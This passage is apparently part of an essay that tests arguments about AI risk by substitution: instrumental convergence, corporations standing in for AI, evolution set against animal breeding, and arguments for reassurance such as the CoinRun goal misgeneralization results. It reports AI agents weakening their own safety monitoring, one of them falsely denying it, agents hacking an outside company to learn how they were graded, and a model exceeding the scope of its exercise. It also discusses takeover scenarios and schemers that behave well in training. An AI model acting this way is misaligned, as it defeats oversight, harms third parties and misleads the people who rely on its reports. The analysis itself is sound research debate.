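The substitution works because something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire a fortune would delay the milk. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

Gallow proves that, for a single decision, random desires are as likely to favour any act A over an alternative B as B over A. But with three or more options, some are more likely than others to be the best. The expected utility of an act with one certain result depends only on how much Sia wants that result. An act with four equally likely results averages her desires for all four, so extremes tend to cancel out. If her desires follow a bell curve, the spread of its possible expected utilities is √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5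 times that of the certain act. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst.

So Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. When she faces a series of decisions, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping her current desires and towards having more choices later, which partly agrees with Turner and colleagues. He finds no bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement as such. Making herself smarter might even leave more to chance, since she can't be sure what a smarter Sia would do. He concludes that these biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

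*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the idea that a rational agent must keep its goals, on the grounds that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. That may be right about what rationality requires, but it is less reassuring about how an AI would behave, since the AI that wanted titanium cubes would still have a reason to protect its goal.

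### The version that depends on training

The argument that survives these tests doesn't need the theorem:

1. Developers reward an AI for achieving results across many varied situations.
2. Choosing actions for their outcomes is usually a good way to achieve results when situations vary.
3. So the AI will probably be goal-directed, at least in situations like those.

The twitching robot is not an objection, because nobody trained it to achieve anything. Grace's household robot is a better objection, since rules might be enough for a narrow job. But rules become less adequate as tasks get longer and more varied. Companies now want AI for such tasks, so many of their systems are likely to pursue goals.

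Line 4 of the original argument moved from pursuing goals to gathering resources and resisting shutdown. We can test that step with a chess engine. It is trained to win and pursues wins in new positions, but it doesn't take over other computers to calculate more moves. However, a chess engine has no information about other computers, while a general AI does, so the engine is weak evidence about such an AI. Mythos 5, which sometimes went beyond the scope of its cybersecurity exercise, is a closer comparison. Its record suggests that a trained system can pursue results beyond the limits people set for it, but how often and how far it does so depends on its training, not on the axioms of expected utility.

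## Replacing AI with corporations, and evolution with animal breeding

Most of the tests so far replaced a property of AI, but we can also keep the property and change what has it. Katja Grace did this in 2022 by replacing AI with corporations in the usual argument for expecting disaster from AI. The same year, Paul Christiano replaced evolution with animal breeding in an argument that compares AI training to evolution.

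### Grace's three steps

Grace wrote the target argument herself, as a summary of what people who worry about AI tend to say. "Superhuman" here means somewhat more capable than the most capable person. With a blank for the AI, it goes roughly like this:

1. Any superhuman ____ is likely to be goal-directed.
2. The future that a goal-directed superhuman ____ wants will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
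3. If most superhuman ____s want such futures, they will be able to take control from people, so the future will very likely be bad.

Grace could reuse most of the reasons people give for each step after filling the blank with "corporation". Goal-directed behaviour is profitable. Nobody knows how to state what people want precisely enough for a company to maximize it safely. "Maximize revenue" is easy to state and useful for a while, but disastrous once the company is powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Since a large company is more intelligent than any one person, it should keep gaining money and influence at people's expense. By this reasoning, we are on course to lose the future to corporations or have already lost it.

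Grace agrees that this describes real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity. Companies' goals differ from ours but overlap with them enough that many people are glad companies exist. Companies also seek power, but governments and other groups mostly keep them in check.

She listed the parallel as an objection to the whole argument rather than to one step. She expected defenders to answer that corporations consist of people, or aren't smart enough, or aren't coherent enough. She replied that the original argument would then have to mention these differences, since none of its steps does. Gaunilo's objection about a perfect island similarly required Anselm to explain why his argument applied to God but not to islands.

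A few of the original reasons didn't carry over to corporations because they concern machine learning, and Grace thought the argument could do without them. That is questionable, because many people believe step 2 mainly on the grounds that developers can't control which goals training produces. A company gets its goals from people, who can at least discuss them in words, so anyone who relies on that reason already has a relevant difference between AI and corporations.

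### Employees who can refuse

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky discusses the other differences. He grants that some companies, such as tobacco companies, have behaved like psychopaths towards the public. But a tobacco company's employees would still object to being turned into paperclips. Executives also have their own interests to protect. If a company had a rival's chief executive killed, the people who arranged it would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to others.

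This difference affects steps 2 and 3. A company's directors, staff and shareholders are people, so it can hardly aim at a future without people, and it can't seize control without their help. This dependence on people gives outsiders less protection. The East India Company, for example, raised its own army, conquered much of India, and ruled there until the British government took over in 1858.

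The reply also implies that companies will become harder to restrain as they need fewer employees. If AI systems did most of a company's work, there would be fewer people to say no. The AI systems might refuse in their place, but only if they had suitable goals, and according to step 2 they will not.

### How smart a company is

Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010. It could hire a very strong player, but it couldn't play much better than that person, so it would lose to the world champion. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the rest of the world. Companies do much better when they can divide up the work. Boeing's engineers together can design a far better airliner than any of them could alone.

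AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between thinking faster, thinking better, and combining many minds. Corporations come closest to the third, but Bostrom reserved the term "collective superintelligence" for something much more powerful.

Adding people to a task that can't be divided helps less and less. To see why, suppose each employee proposes one strategy and the company uses the best one. The quality of the proposals follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

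| Employees | Expected quality of the best proposal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 1,000,000 | 197 |

Going from a thousand employees to a million adds 32 points, about as much as going from one to ten. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that employees don't all make the same mistakes and that managers can recognize the best proposal.

So companies probably don't have the overwhelming intelligence that step 3 relies on. But Grace defined "superhuman" as only somewhat more capable than the best person, and many companies meet that definition on many tasks. A defender who uses this reply has to change the argument to be about AI that keeps improving until it can outmatch humanity as a whole, and then argue that people will build such AI.

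Grace also doubts that intelligence brings power so reliably. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and by her figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. The obvious counterexample is that humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, though Grace suspects that this owes a lot to people's ability to communicate.

### Speed and copying

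A company can do more work by hiring, but it can't make anyone think faster that way. A thousand clerks can check a thousand invoices at once. Extra clerks don't help much, though, when a decision takes five steps of reasoning and each depends on the one before. This is partly why governments, though slow themselves, can often respond to what companies do.

An AI might think much faster than people, run more copies of itself as it gets more computers, and improve its own algorithms, whereas a company can't redesign its employees' brains. The Arbital page suggests that an AI project two months ahead of its nearest rival could use these advantages to build an enormous lead.

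These differences matter for step 3, because whether something can take control depends on whether anyone can react in time. Developers already run many copies of the same model, but Yudkowsky also assumes that the copies would cooperate perfectly, which is harder to establish.

A participant in the debate over Grace's list tested a similar assumption by replacing AI with soldiers. In this version of the argument, weapons have made individual soldiers increasingly powerful, and Spain's conquest of the Inca Empire started with 168 men, so one soldier should eventually be able to take over the world if the trend continues. Nobody expects this, because other soldiers have the same weapons, and a coup needs many people to conspire without being sure they can trust each other. If there are many AIs of similar ability, step 3 needs a reason to expect them to side with each other against people.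 Copies of one model have more in common than soldiers do, which may provide such a reason, but Grace's three steps don't include it.

### If corporations really are that dangerous

Another response to the parallel is to accept its conclusion. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* responds to stories about an AI that pursues a badly chosen goal by saying that we already have something like it. Profit-maximizing firms have added a lot of value to the world, but they also do serious harm in important cases and are very good at getting what they need. *The singularity already happened*, which quotes the post, adds that the time horizon matters, since environmental destruction can take a long time to show. If corporations are slowly ruining the future, the parallel conclusion may be true, and it can't count against the argument about AI.

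The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used the same comparison to dismiss the fear of AI. He argued that technology billionaires imagine an AI that will stop at nothing because their own companies behave that way. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander accepted the resemblance. He wrote that Facebook "knows" that people value meaningful offline friendships, because it is made up of people who know this, but that it has no incentive to act on the knowledge.

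Alexander objected to what Chiang inferred from the resemblance. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, but that doesn't mean nobody will ever build one. He also replaced AI with global warming and Silicon Valley with Hollywood. Many film stars warn about the climate, and some of Hollywood's behaviour is appalling, but that doesn't make global warming a projection of its guilt. The commenter komponisto pointed out that Chiang's comparison could count against AI risk only if capitalism were harmless, and Chiang was arguing the opposite.

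Still, the argument implies something far worse than pollution or lung cancer, and corporations haven't caused it in several centuries. People who think corporations are dangerous can reasonably say the parallel is less decisive than Grace suggests, but most of them don't expect corporations to leave the universe empty.

### Too many differences at once

When Shah replaced corrigibility with capability, he was still talking about the same network, with the same weights and training, so few things could explain a difference between the two properties. Replacing an AI with a corporation changes much more, including where the goals come from, whether the members can refuse, how fast it thinks, and whether it can copy or redesign itself. We can't tell from humanity's survival alongside corporations which of these differences has protected us.

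If each of those five features is present or absent, there are 2^5 = 32 possible combinations. Corporations are one and the AI that people fear is another. To find out which features matter, we would need to see some of the other 30. A company staffed mostly by AI systems would be one of them, since it would keep its owners and legal form but lose most of the employees who could refuse.

The parallel refutes the three-step argument as Grace wrote it, because nothing in those steps distinguishes an AI from a corporation. It doesn't refute a version that adds the premises that AI will become able to outthink humanity as a whole and won't need people's cooperation. The case for disaster is then only as strong as the case for those premises. Grace similarly concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

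### Natural selection and contraception

The evolution analogy is one of Yudkowsky and Soares's main reasons for thinking that developers won't get the goals they train for. It goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes.
2. People don't particularly want to pass on their genes. They want things that used to help, such as sex and rich food, and now that they can, they use contraception and eat ice cream.
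3. So a process that selects for something need not produce minds that want it.
4. So training an AI for the goals its developers intend will not make it want them.

One example can establish the "need not" in line 3, but not the "will not" in line 4. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", no matter how developers train it.

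Defenders of the analogy value it because natural selection is the only process, apart perhaps from AI training, that has produced general intelligence. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and a sceptic, the pessimist offers human evolution as empirical evidence, but the sceptic is disappointed because she had hoped for evidence about AI.

### Breeding people for friendliness

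Christiano made his substitution in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. He thought natural selection was a weak analogy for training, mainly because developers can deliberately shape training. He considered animal breeding a better analogy. If breeders selected people for corrigibility and friendliness, he thought, people would quite likely be corrigible and friendly, at least across the range of behaviour we see today. If the smartest of the friendly people carefully ran the breeding throughout, it might keep working until people were far more able than anyone is now.

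Replacing evolution with animal breeding is a cleaner substitution than Grace's, because breeding and natural selection both work through genes, mutation and generations of offspring, and differ mainly in whether anyone chooses which traits to select for. If they lead to different results, deliberate choice is the obvious explanation.

Nobody has bred people for friendliness, so Christiano's result is a plausible guess. But people have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with humans, without understanding dogs' brains, and most dogs are friendly. So selecting for a trait can produce it. However, dogs have never become clever enough to satisfy their desires in ways their breeders didn't foresee, as people did when they invented contraception.

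Christiano called his lesson from breeding "much more tentative" than Yudkowsky's, and he expected his imaginary programme to break down eventually. He began the same post by agreeing that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently taking power away from humanity.

After the book came out in 2025, a critic complained online that it spent a whole chapter on the analogy without answering Christiano, and that the chapter's online supplement didn't seem to answer him either. An employee of MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, gave a personal reply that used tigers as an example. A tiger's prey can't easily tell orange from green, so natural selection made tigers hard for their prey to see but left them bright orange. Similarly, the employee argued, training affects what developers can detect, and everything else may turn out in ways they wouldn't want. The employee added that dog breeders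 start from an animal whose nature they already know, and that even they couldn't breed the bulldogs and pugs they wanted without causing breathing problems.

The tiger is a better example than the bulldog, since breeders can hear a bulldog wheeze and could select against wheezing if they cared enough. The tiger example also makes much the same point as Byrnes's reply about loss functions, because developers can score what an AI does but not why it does it. This is a good reason to doubt that animal breeding shows AI training is safe.

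The employee also argued that many different systems could pass the same tests, and that most of them would be unlike what the developers intended. The critic answered that this was a counting argument that left out the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. The critic thought the real difficulty was knowing which examples to train on, though developers can choose billions of them, which gives them far more control than any breeder has. Both agreed that the situation was dangerous.

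### Closer comparisons than evolution

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, go further than Christiano in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Mechanize's critics say its work will destroy the world. The three argue that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network directly. Evolution is more like designing a program that trains a network, so its failure to control what people want is weak evidence of what direct training can do.

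They think a person's own learning is a better comparison. Someone raised in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably agree. But human children have social instincts that help them pick up the values around them, and an AI may have nothing equivalent. A shared moral view also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it is meant to produce. Medieval merchants, for example, lived under a ban on interest but found plenty of ways to charge it under another name.

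Evolution also differs from AI training in other ways. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that what an animal learns mostly dies with it, whereas a network keeps what it learned from one training step to the next. The sudden rise in human abilities may therefore have had causes that don't apply to AI. Christiano notes that developers can continue training as an AI becomes more intelligent. Natural selection, by contrast, had far too little time to respond to modern contraception, which spread within a few generations. Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, emphasizes AIs' early training on human writing. Evolution had no counterpart to this, since nothing taught our ancestors about genetic fitness.

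A contributor to *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* argued that someone who knew nothing about neural networks would do better to compare them to evolution than to a car or a rock. But the contributor thought that a fairly small amount of knowledge about how networks learn makes the comparison unnecessary, and that brains are a closer match.

### The colleague who brings cookies

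Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because developers trained it until it seemed friendly, and because most of the goals that could make it act friendly would turn out badly if it pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues replace the AI with a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and most of the possible goals that involve sharing cookies aren't generous. But nobody would take the poisoning theory seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

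This works well against the claim about most possible goals, which is another counting argument, but less well against the point about training. Nobody selected the colleague from thousands of candidates for seeming generous, and we have a lifetime of experience with colleagues. If a company had kept adjusting a new kind of creature until it brought cookies, we would have more reason to wonder why it brought them.

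Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from real models, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks, flattery, and the episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They see these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is rare and recognizably human. The Grok case may not support either side, because the model's instructions allegedly told it not to avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims, according to *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. A reader of the essay also pointed out that an AI doesn't need alien goals to be dangerous, since a selfish human with superhuman intelligence would be dangerous too.

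Finally, Barnett and colleagues dispute the claim that developers will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe. Their example is a corporation, Microsoft, which would be hard for anyone to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world. They expect AI to spend some time at a similar stage, when developers can still find and fix problems. Anthropic's sandbox results are the sort of progress they have in mind, unless evaluation awareness explains those results.

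Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that developers must succeed on the first try that matters, but disagreed that they can learn nothing beforehand. Microsoft is a good example of learning from earlier failures, but it can't show that the lessons will still hold for an AI that nobody could stop.

The evolution analogy is a sound warning that selection can produce intelligent beings that don't want what it selected for, as has happened at least once. But breeding shows that the result depends on who is selecting and what they can detect, so the analogy can't support a claim as strong as "vanishingly unlikely". Breeding doesn't justify much confidence that selection will produce the intended desires either, because no breeder has dealt with an animal smarter than the breeder.

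## Applying the test to arguments for reassurance

An argument for calm can prove too much as easily as an argument for alarm, as Alexander showed when he replaced AI with climate change. Three published arguments for calm deserve the same test: that useful networks probably have the right goals, that people will make AI safe by trial and error, and that safety work does more harm than good.

### Useful networks and unwanted goals

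In their AI Optimists essay, Belrose and Pope wrote that deep learning "is strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want", since otherwise it would have no economic use. They were answering the hazy argument about overfitting, but it is easy to extend the thought to goals:

1. Deep learning usually generalizes the way people want, or it wouldn't be useful.
2. ____ is a way of generalizing that people don't want.
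3. So ____ is unlikely.

If we fill the blanks with "learning an unwanted goal", the argument is a reason not to worry much. To test it, we need to fill them instead with an unwanted kind of generalization that we know happens.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. The network trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, and the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the network still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

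The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. This differs from overfitting, because the network could finish levels it had never seen. So the evidence that networks seldom overfit doesn't show that they learn the goal their developers intended.

To find out what the network was aiming for, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the player could pass through. The network reached that wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the main experiment and compared the trained network with a crude program that always moves right, sometimes jumping. They also tried two networks trained with their own method.

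| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Crude program that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained network | 59.13% |
| Network that pursues both possible goals | 65.42% |
| Network that a person has told which goal is right | 71.70% |

The crude program does so well because the coin is often in its path. The ordinary network beat it by only 3.63 percentage points, which could easily come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

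If we put "learning to run right instead of fetching the coin" in the blanks, the first two lines are still true, but the third is false, since training produced this result consistently. The argument fails because a network's usefulness depends on the situations in which people use it. Anyone whose coins were always on the right would have found this network useful without learning what it would do with a coin on the left.

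A defender's best reply comes from the same experiment. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, the network became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result: after training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level, the network could find them anywhere. These results also count against pessimists who argue from the number of possible rules a network could learn. A vast number of other rules would fit those 2,000 levels without amounting to "get the coin", yet a little variety pushed the network towards the rule people wanted.

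The method used by Armstrong and colleagues suggests another remedy. Their system used some new levels, without scores, to identify two goals that fitted its training equally well. It could then show a person a picture of success for each goal, and the person could choose the right one. A single answer raised its result to 71.70%.

Both remedies work best when somebody can tell which situations would expose the wrong goal. That was easy in CoinRun, which has one coin and one direction. It was harder in a maze where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, but the network kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained a network to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. They report that it went for the gem 89% of the time. Its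 training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, and the developers of a general AI can't list every such ambiguity in advance.

Unwanted generalization also occurs in systems that companies rely on for real work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two cases that October in which its agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not rank the incidents among its most severe. The company thinks the behavior may be "benign" over-persistence, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. The cases show that a useful system can misjudge what people want even in a matter as important as its own monitoring, though they don't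 show that the agents wanted to escape oversight.

Two incidents among a huge number of tasks might still count as "unlikely". But if one task in 100,000 goes wrong and agents carry out a million tasks a day, ten tasks go wrong every day. Customers will put up with this if each failure does little harm, so their continuing to pay shows only that failures have done little enough harm so far.

A weaker argument passes the test. When developers know which situations would reveal an unwanted goal and can train on those situations, they can often remove the goal. This is reassuring about many ordinary failures, but it offers little reassurance about schemers, which behave well in training anyway.

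### Safety by trial and error

Another reassuring argument appeals to history:

1. People have made new technologies safe by using them, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it.
2. ____ is a new technology.
3. So people will make ____ safe in the same way.

Trial and error works well for air travel. It would have worked badly for nuclear weapons in 1945, because it depends on surviving the errors, and the failure that people most feared was a nuclear war.

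Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue much more carefully in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades. They think the risk of an AI causing a catastrophe by misunderstanding its instructions is speculative, because organizations won't let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. In their example, someone sends a robot to the shop for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

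They also look at how earlier technologies became safer. Steamboat, mining and aviation companies once competed by neglecting safety, and the authors think such races end when regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause. The self-driving car industry did better. Waymo, which had the strongest reputation for caution, pulled ahead of Cruise and Uber, whose weaker safety records helped end their projects.

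Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a counterexample. People survived its early failures, but regulators were slow to respond, partly because it is hard to prove that a company's product caused a particular harm. When an airliner crashes, investigators can usually find out why. So trial and error also works only if people can tell what went wrong.

Computer worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine, met both conditions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes how worms did billions of dollars of damage, and how attackers for a while had such an advantage that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. People responded by improving browsers and operating systems, fixing flaws faster, and paying outsiders to report them.

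Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis and compare accidents with civilian AI to accidents with nuclear power, so it would be unfair to treat nuclear weapons as something they overlooked. The damage from such accidents is mostly local, which gives governments a strong reason to prevent them. Nuclear weapons are a counterexample to the three lines above, but not to a version that distinguishes weapons from civilian accidents.

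A bank employee is a better test of the claim about proving reliable in small things first, because banks also make people prove themselves in minor jobs before trusting them with large sums. This weeds out careless employees, but a patient thief can behave honestly for years. Likewise, gradually increasing an AI's responsibilities protects better against incompetence than against deceit.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to catch deception, and rely on further defences if those checks fail. Banks similarly use audits and limit what any one person can take. The comparison therefore gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's main recommendation, which is resilience, or society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes. But a bank can absorb a theft only if the thief can't take everything.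 They accept that there could be such exceptions, including a company so powerful that its mistakes might bring down civilization before they put it out of business.

The incidents of 2026 are mixed evidence for the trial-and-error argument. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses one in which hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Everybody survived, and developers could learn from the incident, as the argument predicts. But the argument also assumes that mistakes made during a test don't matter much, and this test harmed an outside company.

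*AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects might arrive gradually at first without AI being like earlier technologies, although its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy. The objection is sound, because a gradual start gives people time to learn but doesn't guarantee that later failures will resemble earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves don't expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they complain that governments have invested too little in resilience. Their argument is therefore less reassuring than the simple appeal to history, and much harder to refute.

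### Whether safety work makes things worse

In *AI Safety* (2024), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne assume that AI threatens humanity but argue that we still shouldn't try to make it safe. Because they accept the threat, their argument is reassuring only to people who don't want to pay for safety work.

They begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for some chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her to climb higher first, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones. It would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

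1. We are sure that ____ will fail at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect ____ to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures lead us to expect that ____ will be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make the world worse.
5. So we shouldn't provide safety measures for ____.

The same argument can be made with "air travel" in the blanks. Some airliner will crash. Maintenance checklists made flying safer, which may have encouraged airlines to buy bigger planes, and more people die when a bigger plane crashes. By this reasoning, airlines should never have adopted checklists.

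The authors discuss this example. They say lines 2 and 3 don't easily carry over to checklists, sterile surgical instruments or door locks, because these don't obviously make anything more dangerous. Locking your door, for example, doesn't make burglars more powerful. In a footnote they consider whether checklists did lead to bigger planes and worse crashes, and answer that the benefits of cheap travel would still clearly outweigh the occasional crash. They add that their argument would be stronger for a vehicle that carried millions of people.

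That is a fair defence, but if benefits can make line 2 false for aviation, they might also make it false for AI. Cappelen and colleagues reply that weighing AI's benefits against a final catastrophe is highly speculative. They may well be right, but then line 2 is speculative too.

Aviation also shows a problem with looking only at the first failure. Suppose a technology does 1 unit of damage if it fails in its first year, 2 in its second, and so on. Without safety measures, it fails every year for ten years and does 55 units of damage in total. With them, it fails only in years five and ten, so the total falls to 15, even though the first failure is five times as bad.

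The authors consider a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. They agree that we should save the village even though the first successful attack will then be on the town. But they reply that we can't be so certain about AI, since losing the village might prompt the town to protect itself. This reply depends on a safety measure doing some good. A better reply would be that the first failure of a very powerful AI might also be the last, because nobody would be left to harm.

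Bridges provide a test of Line 1. The authors think that safety measures can't keep pace with AI because the measures depend on fallible people and each step towards perfection is harder than the last. Both points apply to bridges, yet bridges have become far longer and busier without their collapses becoming steadily deadlier. The authors can point to a relevant difference, though. A bridge can kill only the people on or near it, whereas the authors think the damage AI could do may have no limit, so safety would have to come arbitrarily close to perfection.

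Even then, the chance of a failure depends on the period considered. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing within a thousand years. If safety work cuts the yearly chance to 1 in 100,000, the 63% falls to about 1%. The comparison with the climber is misleading in this respect, because chalk doesn't affect whether she falls.

The authors write that much interesting philosophy consists of apparently sound reasoning that leads to "a highly implausible conclusion", and that readers should take their argument in that spirit. Anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to decide which premise to give up. But the authors also call the argument remarkably robust, and suggest that people who accept it might consider banning some kinds of AI research. This fits the example of the climber, whose best option is to come down. Someone who accepted every premise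 would therefore have a reason to stop building AI, rather than to build it carelessly.

### Signs that a critic is misusing the test

A critic who applies the test only to opponents' arguments will miss any faults in their own. Critics can check for this bias by asking whether they would accept the same parallel if it threatened their view. For example, someone who likes Belrose and Pope's overfitting parallel should also try the CoinRun network in the argument from usefulness, and someone who cites CoinRun as a warning should mention how much varying 2% of the levels helped.

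Some critics choose a substitute whose truth is in dispute. Social media is a weak counterexample to trial and error because, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, research on its harms remains inconclusive and contested. A reader who thinks those harms are small won't see a failure of trial and error. An airline crash is a better example because people agree that it happened and usually agree about why.

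It is also a bad sign when a critic ignores a relevant difference that the other side has already stated. Someone who answers Cappelen and colleagues only by mentioning aeroplane checklists has repeated a point from their paper as though it were an objection. The critic needs to explain why the paper's treatment of checklists fails, for example by showing that it makes line 2 speculative. The same applies to anyone who cites nuclear weapons against Narayanan and Kapoor.

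Finally, a critic may treat a refuted argument as proof of the opposite. In the AI Optimists essay, Belrose and Pope wrote that once we reject the principle of indifference, there is "very little reason left to worry" about scheming. But a failed argument only returns us to what we believed before we heard it. Their conclusion follows only if nearly every reason to worry relied on that principle and we had little worry to begin with. Pessimists can make the same mistake by treating the CoinRun experiment, which shows that a useful network can learn the wrong goal, as proof that most networks do.
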